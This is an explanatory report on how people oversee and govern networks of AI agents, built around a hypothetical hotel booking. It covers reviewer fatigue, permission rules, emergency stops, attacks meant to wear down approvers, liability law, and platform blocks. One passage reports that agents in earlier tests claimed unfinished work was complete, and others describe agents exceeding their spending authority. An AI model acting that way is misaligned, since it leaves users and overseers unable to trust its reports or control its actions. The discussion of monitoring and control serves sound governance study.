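The chance never falls below 20%. On the 60th request, it is 1 − 0.02 × 35, or 30%. Turan applied this formula to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them hard to judge. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When a language model approved the apparently safest actions and referred the other 64% to the reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. More review made the system less safe, but this follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Turan knew of no study that had measured how quickly people tire when they review agents.

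In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For another, a model allowed eight routine actions and referred the rest to the participants. The last group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

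| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people with their own rules did worst, mainly because 81% of their rules were "ask". People had approved most of the unrequested actions that went ahead. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the difference, since this group saw fewer requests than those who approved everything. The comparison of approval rates is uncertain, though, because people in this group saw a request only if they had chosen "ask".

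Some approvals may also have been sensible. Nearly everyone allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counted the call as overreach because it was outside the task, but a traveller might welcome it.

People who judged every action took about eight seconds on each. At that speed, the travel company's reviewer could easily handle 60 requests an hour, but working that quickly would be poor evidence of careful review. Yan's participants approved two in five of the unrequested actions. Their session lasted about eleven minutes, with short descriptions and no real money at stake.

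### Approve each step, or set limits and audit?

One view is that a person should approve every consequential step. Approval suits decisions that depend on something the agent doesn't know, such as whether Hannah would give up free cancellation for a quieter room. Yan's results give this view some support. People who decided case by case blocked more unrequested actions than those who wrote rules, and still allowed 94% of the necessary ones. Approval gates also helped in Kotalwar and colleagues' simulated teams, although the researchers tested the gates together with a shared memory.

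The opposing view is that people should set limits in advance and then audit a sample of what the agents did. A firm limit works as well at the end of the day as at the start. In Yan's study, the few "never" rules stopped 31 unrequested actions without interrupting anybody, but they also blocked 11 necessary ones. Every attempt to read private data was unrequested, so a "never" rule for private data would not have blocked any necessary action, yet only 10 of the 35 people chose one. People may need more precise options, such as a maximum price or a list of approved recipients, before they will set firm limits.

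Auditing also misses most individual mistakes. An auditor who checks 30 of the travel company's 1,200 decisions an hour has a 2.5% chance of seeing any particular mistake. If 1% of decisions are wrong, she will find about one mistake every three hours. Over a few weeks, this would show whether an agent keeps booking the wrong dates, but it won't prevent a single mistake like the one that leaves the three friends without a room in Trieste.

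Experienced users seem to approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often, according to Anthropic data cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Interrupting only works if the user is watching and the action takes long enough to stop, and a payment may go through before anyone can react.

The evidence favours firm limits for anything people can specify in advance, and human approval for the few irreversible steps that still require judgement. Audits can then reveal where a limit is wrong. NIST's warning against asking people to approve everything supports this approach. Attackers are another reason to keep approval requests few. The Singapore Consensus also reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down. In a federated network, a counterparty could do this by sending Hannah's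 agent a series of small changes that each need her approval.

No one has properly tested either approach among people with different interests. Yan's participants each supervised one assistant and answered only for themselves. Mentioning Joe's appointments requires his permission, and neither Hannah's approval nor a limit she sets can replace it.

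## Who sets the rules, and who answers for harm?

Hannah can tell her own agent what to do, but her instructions don't bind the broker or the hotel. The friends need rules that the companies behind all the agents have accepted, and a way to make a company pay when its agent breaks the rules.

### Two layers of rules

Reid and colleagues divide a shared framework into two layers. The agreement layer contains the members' promises, such as how they will configure their agents, who pays when something goes wrong and how they settle disputes. The infrastructure layer is the technology they share, including message formats, identity checks, and systems that monitor traffic or stop it in an emergency. Each member also has controls that only it can operate. A network that covers the trip to Trieste might divide the work like this:

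| Problem | Agreement | Shared infrastructure | Each party alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents interpret "deadline" differently | A definition: the last moment for free cancellation, in the hotel's local time | Rejects messages without a time and time zone | Hannah's agent restates the terms before it books |
| An agent books without authority | A duty to recheck the customer's limit before committing | Holds each booking for an hour before it becomes binding | Hannah approves every payment |
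| An attacker takes over the broker's agent | A duty to warn the other members | Slows or blocks that agent's messages | The broker shuts the agent down |
| The friends lose money | Who pays, up to what sum, and who decides | Keeps signed records of each handoff | Each company keeps logs and buys insurance |

Neither layer is enough alone. Software can reject a message that has no time zone, but it can't make the hotel return €765.

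To show why the duty to recheck authority matters, Reid and colleagues describe a company that lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on servers. The company realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller has done nothing wrong, and the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would have given the company time to cancel.

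An emergency stop is the hardest control to assign, because anyone who can halt every member's agents comes close to governing the network. Reid and colleagues suggest responding in stages, from limiting how fast agents may act to pausing the whole system. They want the triggers kept secret so that agents can't stay just below them. But then a hotel that loses a weekend's bookings to a stop can't check whether the stop followed the rules. The network could show the triggers to an independent auditor and end each stop after a fixed time unless the members vote to extend it.

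The friends probably won't sign the agreement themselves. They accept the terms of the companies that make their agents, so the agreement helps them only if it gives customers a right to complain.

### One wrong booking in four logs

Suppose the friends ask for 13 to 16 May and arrive to find that the hotel expects them a week later. Their request went through four organisations, including a reservation service that connects brokers to hotels.

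| Organisation | Its reference | Its log |
|---|---|---|
| Company behind Hannah's agent | Task 71 | Asked the broker for 13 to 16 May |
| Broker | Order 4418 | Received 13 to 16 May; asked the reservation service for 13 to 16 May |
| Reservation service | Request R-902 | Received 20 to 23 May; asked the hotel for 20 to 23 May |
| Hotel | Booking 311 | Received and confirmed 20 to 23 May |

The broker and the reservation service each have a log that indicates the other made the mistake, and either company could have edited its log after the friends complained. It may also be hard to prove that the four entries concern the same booking, since each has a different reference and the broker may have sent the service a dozen requests in the same minute. Reid and colleagues call this a "broken attribution chain".

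In an ordinary American civil case, a plaintiff has to show that her version is more likely than not to be true. If a court thinks the broker and the reservation service are equally likely to have changed the dates, Hannah could sue each of them for negligence and lose both times, even though one of them almost certainly caused the error.

To prevent this, all four organisations would have to use the same reference number from Hannah's request to the hotel's confirmation, and link each agent to a company that the others can verify. Reid and colleagues also want each member to sign a record of its own agents' actions in a shared log that reveals later changes, although the broker could still sign a false entry.

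Receipts would close much of that gap. If the reservation service had to sign a copy of every message it received, the broker could settle the argument by producing a receipt for 13 to 16 May. The members would also need to record when each agent last checked its authority, keep the records until after the trip, and agree on who may open them in a dispute.

Even a complete trace doesn't establish who should pay for harm. If Hannah's agent asked for "the weekend after Joe's appointment" and the broker's agent picked the wrong weekend, the records would show the misunderstanding, but somebody would still have to judge whose fault it was. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft about disputes between agents, similarly distinguishes a valid cryptographic proof from a fulfilled contract.

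A network can spare customers much of this by deciding in advance who answers to them. The EU's Package Travel Directive does so for holidays by making a company that sells a flight and a hotel together as a package responsible for both, whoever provides them, and for errors in the booking process. Under such a rule, the broker would compensate Hannah and then use the logs to recover the money from the reservation service. The company isn't responsible for booking errors attributable to the traveller, and it is unclear whether a mistake by Hannah's own agent would count as hers.

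### Who writes the rules?

Four kinds of rule-maker are available, and they differ mainly in whom they can bind.

| Rule-maker | Whom it can bind | What it can do to a rule-breaker | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members, by agreement | Companies that sign | Fine or expel them | Customers and small firms may have no vote |
| A platform | Anyone who wants to use it | Block them at once | It may favour its own business |
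| A standards foundation | Nobody, unless they adopt the standard | Refuse to recognise a product as compatible | The largest funders may have the most influence |
| A state | Anyone within its territory | Impose fines, bans and court orders | Rules differ across borders, and the state may misuse its access |

Members agree on rules most easily when they face the same threat. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns but not customers' data. A broker and a hotel share fewer interests, because a generous cancellation rule costs the hotel money.

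The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts A2A and MCP, writes narrower rules. When it opened in December 2025, its governing board took charge of budgets, recruitment and the approval of new projects, while each project kept control of its technical direction. Eight companies joined as top-level members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. This structure makes it harder for Google to change A2A alone. But the projects only define what a valid message looks like. They can't order a broker to refund Hannah, and none of the eight companies is a hotel group or consumer organisation.

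In China, the state is taking a larger role. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* relays a South China Morning Post report on the country's first national standard for connecting agents. The standard has seven parts and is meant to give all agents a unified system of identity management. Such a system could make the four logs much easier to match. It could also let the authorities see which agents a person uses, or exclude a company by refusing to identify its agents. Chinese national standards can be compulsory or recommended, so the effect depends partly on which kind this one is.

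### When a platform shuts agents out

Amazon's block on Muse in September 2026 shows how quickly a platform can act. No other company had to agree, and Muse's users had no say. Amazon cites security and privacy, but it also has a commercial motive. The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?* puts Amazon's expected advertising sales for the year at nearly $84 billion, much of it from merchants who pay for higher placement in search results. That placement is worth less if agents do the searching. Amazon also has its own agent that buys from other companies' websites.

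Other platforms admit only certain agents. According to Inc. Russia (2026), Resy restricts outside agents but allows access through ChatGPT and Claude. Target approves its own agent and those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and can change the list at any time. Booking.com requires permission in advance, so Hannah's agent might be unable to book a room there even if she has an account.

Lists of approved agents keep out careless ones, but they favour companies large enough to negotiate. The maker of a new agent has to persuade each site separately, whereas in a federated network it could qualify once. Some blocks are also accidental. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that Walmart's checks for human visitors stopped Meta's Muse, even though Walmart is a Meta partner. A network could require platforms to give a reason for each block and offer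 an appeal, which would help users tell deliberate blocks from accidental ones.

Amazon has also gone to court to keep an agent off its site. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off the site, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law. A district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it on 4 August 2026.

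The law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that "whoever" means a person and that the assistant is only a tool. On that view, the user accessed Amazon with the assistant's help, and Perplexity didn't access it. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the panel was also reluctant to interpret an anti-hacking law so broadly that it might expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

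The ruling depends on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's own computer, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, so those servers never contact Amazon's directly. Muse, by contrast, runs on a computer in Meta's cloud. A court might still decide that the user is the one who visits Amazon, but the Ninth Circuit hasn't said so.

The case is not over. The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then amended its complaint to allege that Perplexity had told the appeals court something its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). On 1 December, a judge narrowed the new complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against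 Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). Platforms can still sue over breaches of their terms of service (Mondaq, *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?*, 2026).

### Does an agent's agreement bind its user?

American law accepted contracts between programs long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule but requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind.

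A contract between Hannah's agent and the hotel can therefore be valid. The case is harder if her agent ignores her instructions and accepts a non-refundable rate. If a human assistant did this, the hotel could often hold Hannah to the deal by showing that she had made the assistant appear authorised. But the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so courts would have to decide how far the rules for human agents apply.

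The 1999 act also contains two rules about mistakes. One lets an individual escape the result of an error she made while dealing with a company's automated system, if the system gave her no chance to correct it. This rule wasn't written for errors by the individual's own agent. The other applies when both sides have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. If only one side follows the procedure, and it would have caught the error, that side can escape the result. A network that required agents to restate the terms before booking might give its members that protection.

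In the EU, whether an agent's acceptance binds its user depends mainly on national contract law, but consumers have some common protections. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, an online order that commits a consumer to pay must have a button that makes this clear, or the consumer isn't bound. The EU's Court of Justice applied the rule to a hotel booking in *Fuhrmann-2* (2022). A guest had reserved four rooms through Booking.com with a button labelled "complete booking" and never arrived, and the hotel wanted €2,240. The court held that only the words on the button count, and left a German court to decide whether "booking" clearly implies payment. It is unclear what would have to replace the label when an agent books by sending a message instead of pressing a button.

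A 2024 United Nations model law offers states a compromise. It attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it. But an optional provision stops the other party from relying on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. Under this provision, if Hannah's agent offered €8,500 for an €85 room, the hotel couldn't keep the money. If the agent accepted an ordinary non-refundable rate, the hotel would have no reason to suspect a mistake, so the provision wouldn't protect her.

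### Proving what the terms were

The Legal Context Protocol addresses the narrower problem of disputes in which the two sides disagree about which terms applied. The American Arbitration Association, which runs a large private system for settling disputes, launched it in June 2026 with the technology company Integra Ledger. Google, IBM and Wayfair are among the founding contributors.

A hotel that adopts the protocol puts a small file at a standard address on its website, and the file points to the hotel's terms. The protocol has four optional levels.

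| Level | What the hotel or Hannah's agent does | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational | The hotel publishes its terms where agents can find them | Hannah's agent could have read them |
| 2. Provable | The parties record a fingerprint of the terms with the transaction | Which version applied |
| 3. Signed | Hannah's agent signs its acceptance | That somebody holding its key agreed |
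| 4. Integrated | The terms name a court or arbitrator and the governing law | Where to take a dispute |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the document. Changing one word of the terms changes the code, so a hotel that offered free cancellation in March can't claim in May that the rate was always non-refundable. Both sides need to keep their copies, because nobody can reconstruct the terms from the code.

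The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* states that the protocol doesn't make an agreement enforceable. The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E*, a legal guide that accompanies the draft specification, finds no binding authority on whether an agent commits its user just by transacting with a service that has published its terms. Consumer law can also override what the parties agreed. The evidence may even hurt the friends, because if Hannah's agent misread the cancellation clause and signed, the hotel would have excellent proof that the agent had accepted.

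The association also has a commercial interest, since it charges for arbitration and parties can name it in their terms. It plans to hand the protocol to a neutral foundation, which would reduce that conflict of interest.

### Who pays for damage?

When an agent causes damage, the claim has to be against its user, its maker or the company that deployed it. Companies are unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the software. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), where the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, a Canadian tribunal similarly rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

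A claimant must still prove what went wrong and show that her loss falls into a category the law covers. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by defective software doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless. If the maker defies a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, which helps claimants when the maker holds all the logs.

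The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data such as photos, but not purely financial loss. Hannah might have a claim against her agent's maker if the agent wiped her photo library, but if it booked the wrong weekend, she would have to rely on her contracts or national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

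American tort law varies by state. Many states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, and courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. For the friends, the contract with the broker would again matter more than a claim that the software was defective.

Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan Chase's chief financial officer, warned in October that customers who share their bank login could be responsible if an agent does something they didn't want, Engadget reports. Regulation E, which limits American consumers' liability for unauthorised transfers, partly supports him, because it generally doesn't protect customers against transfers by a person they gave access to until they tell the bank to stop accepting them. The rule was written with people in mind, and whether an agent or its maker counts as such a person hasn't been tested.

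### What email and Mastodon suggest

Email has been a federation for decades. Anyone can run a mail server, and no single authority decides which servers may send messages. Volunteers and companies therefore built blocklists of addresses that send spam. A receiving server can check the sender's address against a list such as Spamhaus's and reject the message if the address is listed. Each server's operator chooses which lists to trust, so the network can contain abuse without a central authority.

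Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, uses a blunter version of the same defence. Any server can stop exchanging posts with another. When Gab, a social network popular with the far right, adopted Mastodon's software in 2019, many servers blocked it. Gab kept operating, but its users couldn't reach people on those servers.

The threat of being cut off is usually more serious for a small member than for a large one. Suppose a personal-agent company brings a hotel in Trieste 40% of its guests, while the hotel provides 0.1% of the company's bookings. Even if the same rules apply to both, only the company can seriously threaten the other by blocking it, because the hotel might close without those guests, while the company would lose very little business without the hotel.

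Large email providers have this kind of power. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their messages, offer an easy way to unsubscribe and keep spam complaints low. The requirements were sensible and made email safer, but few businesses could realistically refuse them. In "Challenges in the Decentralised Web" (2019), Aravindh Raman and colleagues found that Mastodon's users and content were also concentrated on a small share of its servers.

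A network of agents could publish the reason for each exclusion, set an end date, and send appeals to a body that the largest members don't control. It would also need a rule for unfinished transactions, though email and Mastodon can mostly do without one. A blocked email is an inconvenience, but if the network cuts off a broker that has already taken payment, the broker's customers may arrive in Trieste without rooms. The network should stop the broker from accepting new bookings but let it honour, change or refund existing ones.

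### Separating rule-making, execution and judgement

Ruan (2026) proposes a more ambitious remedy in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*. An agent that plans a task, carries it out and judges the result has what Ruan calls a "logic monopoly". The broker's agent would have one if it chose the hotel, made the booking and then judged whether its own work met the friends' conditions.

The proposal divides these powers among three independent branches. Rule-makers set a task's limits in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain. Agents work within those limits on secure hardware that records what they do. Separate adjudicators check the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step, and pass disputes to an online organisation that would act as a court. Agents put down deposits and lose money if they break the rules.

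In the trip example, the friends' conditions would be fixed before the broker's agent began, and another party would check the booking against those conditions before any money moved. This would help because agents in earlier tests often reported unfinished work as complete. It could also keep a careful company from losing business to careless ones, since every member would have to pay for the same checks.

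But Ruan's paper is a working draft that has not been peer reviewed, and its only example of the full system is a hypothetical case about financial settlement between countries. Ruan's organisation, the NetX Foundation, has its own blockchain and token, so it could profit if others adopted the design.

Several assumptions behind Ruan's proposal remain untested. The branches might not be independent if their agents run on the same model. People would have to express their conditions precisely enough for a program to enforce them. If influence over the court depends on owning tokens, a large broker could buy more influence over cases about its own conduct. Ruan acknowledges that the paper doesn't establish when participants should accept such a body's decisions as legitimate.

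The plan also treats agents as legally identifiable businesses. But the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's assistant a tool, and California doesn't let a company defend itself by saying its AI acted autonomously. Unless the law changes, a judgment against an agent will matter to Hannah only if a person or company has to pay it.
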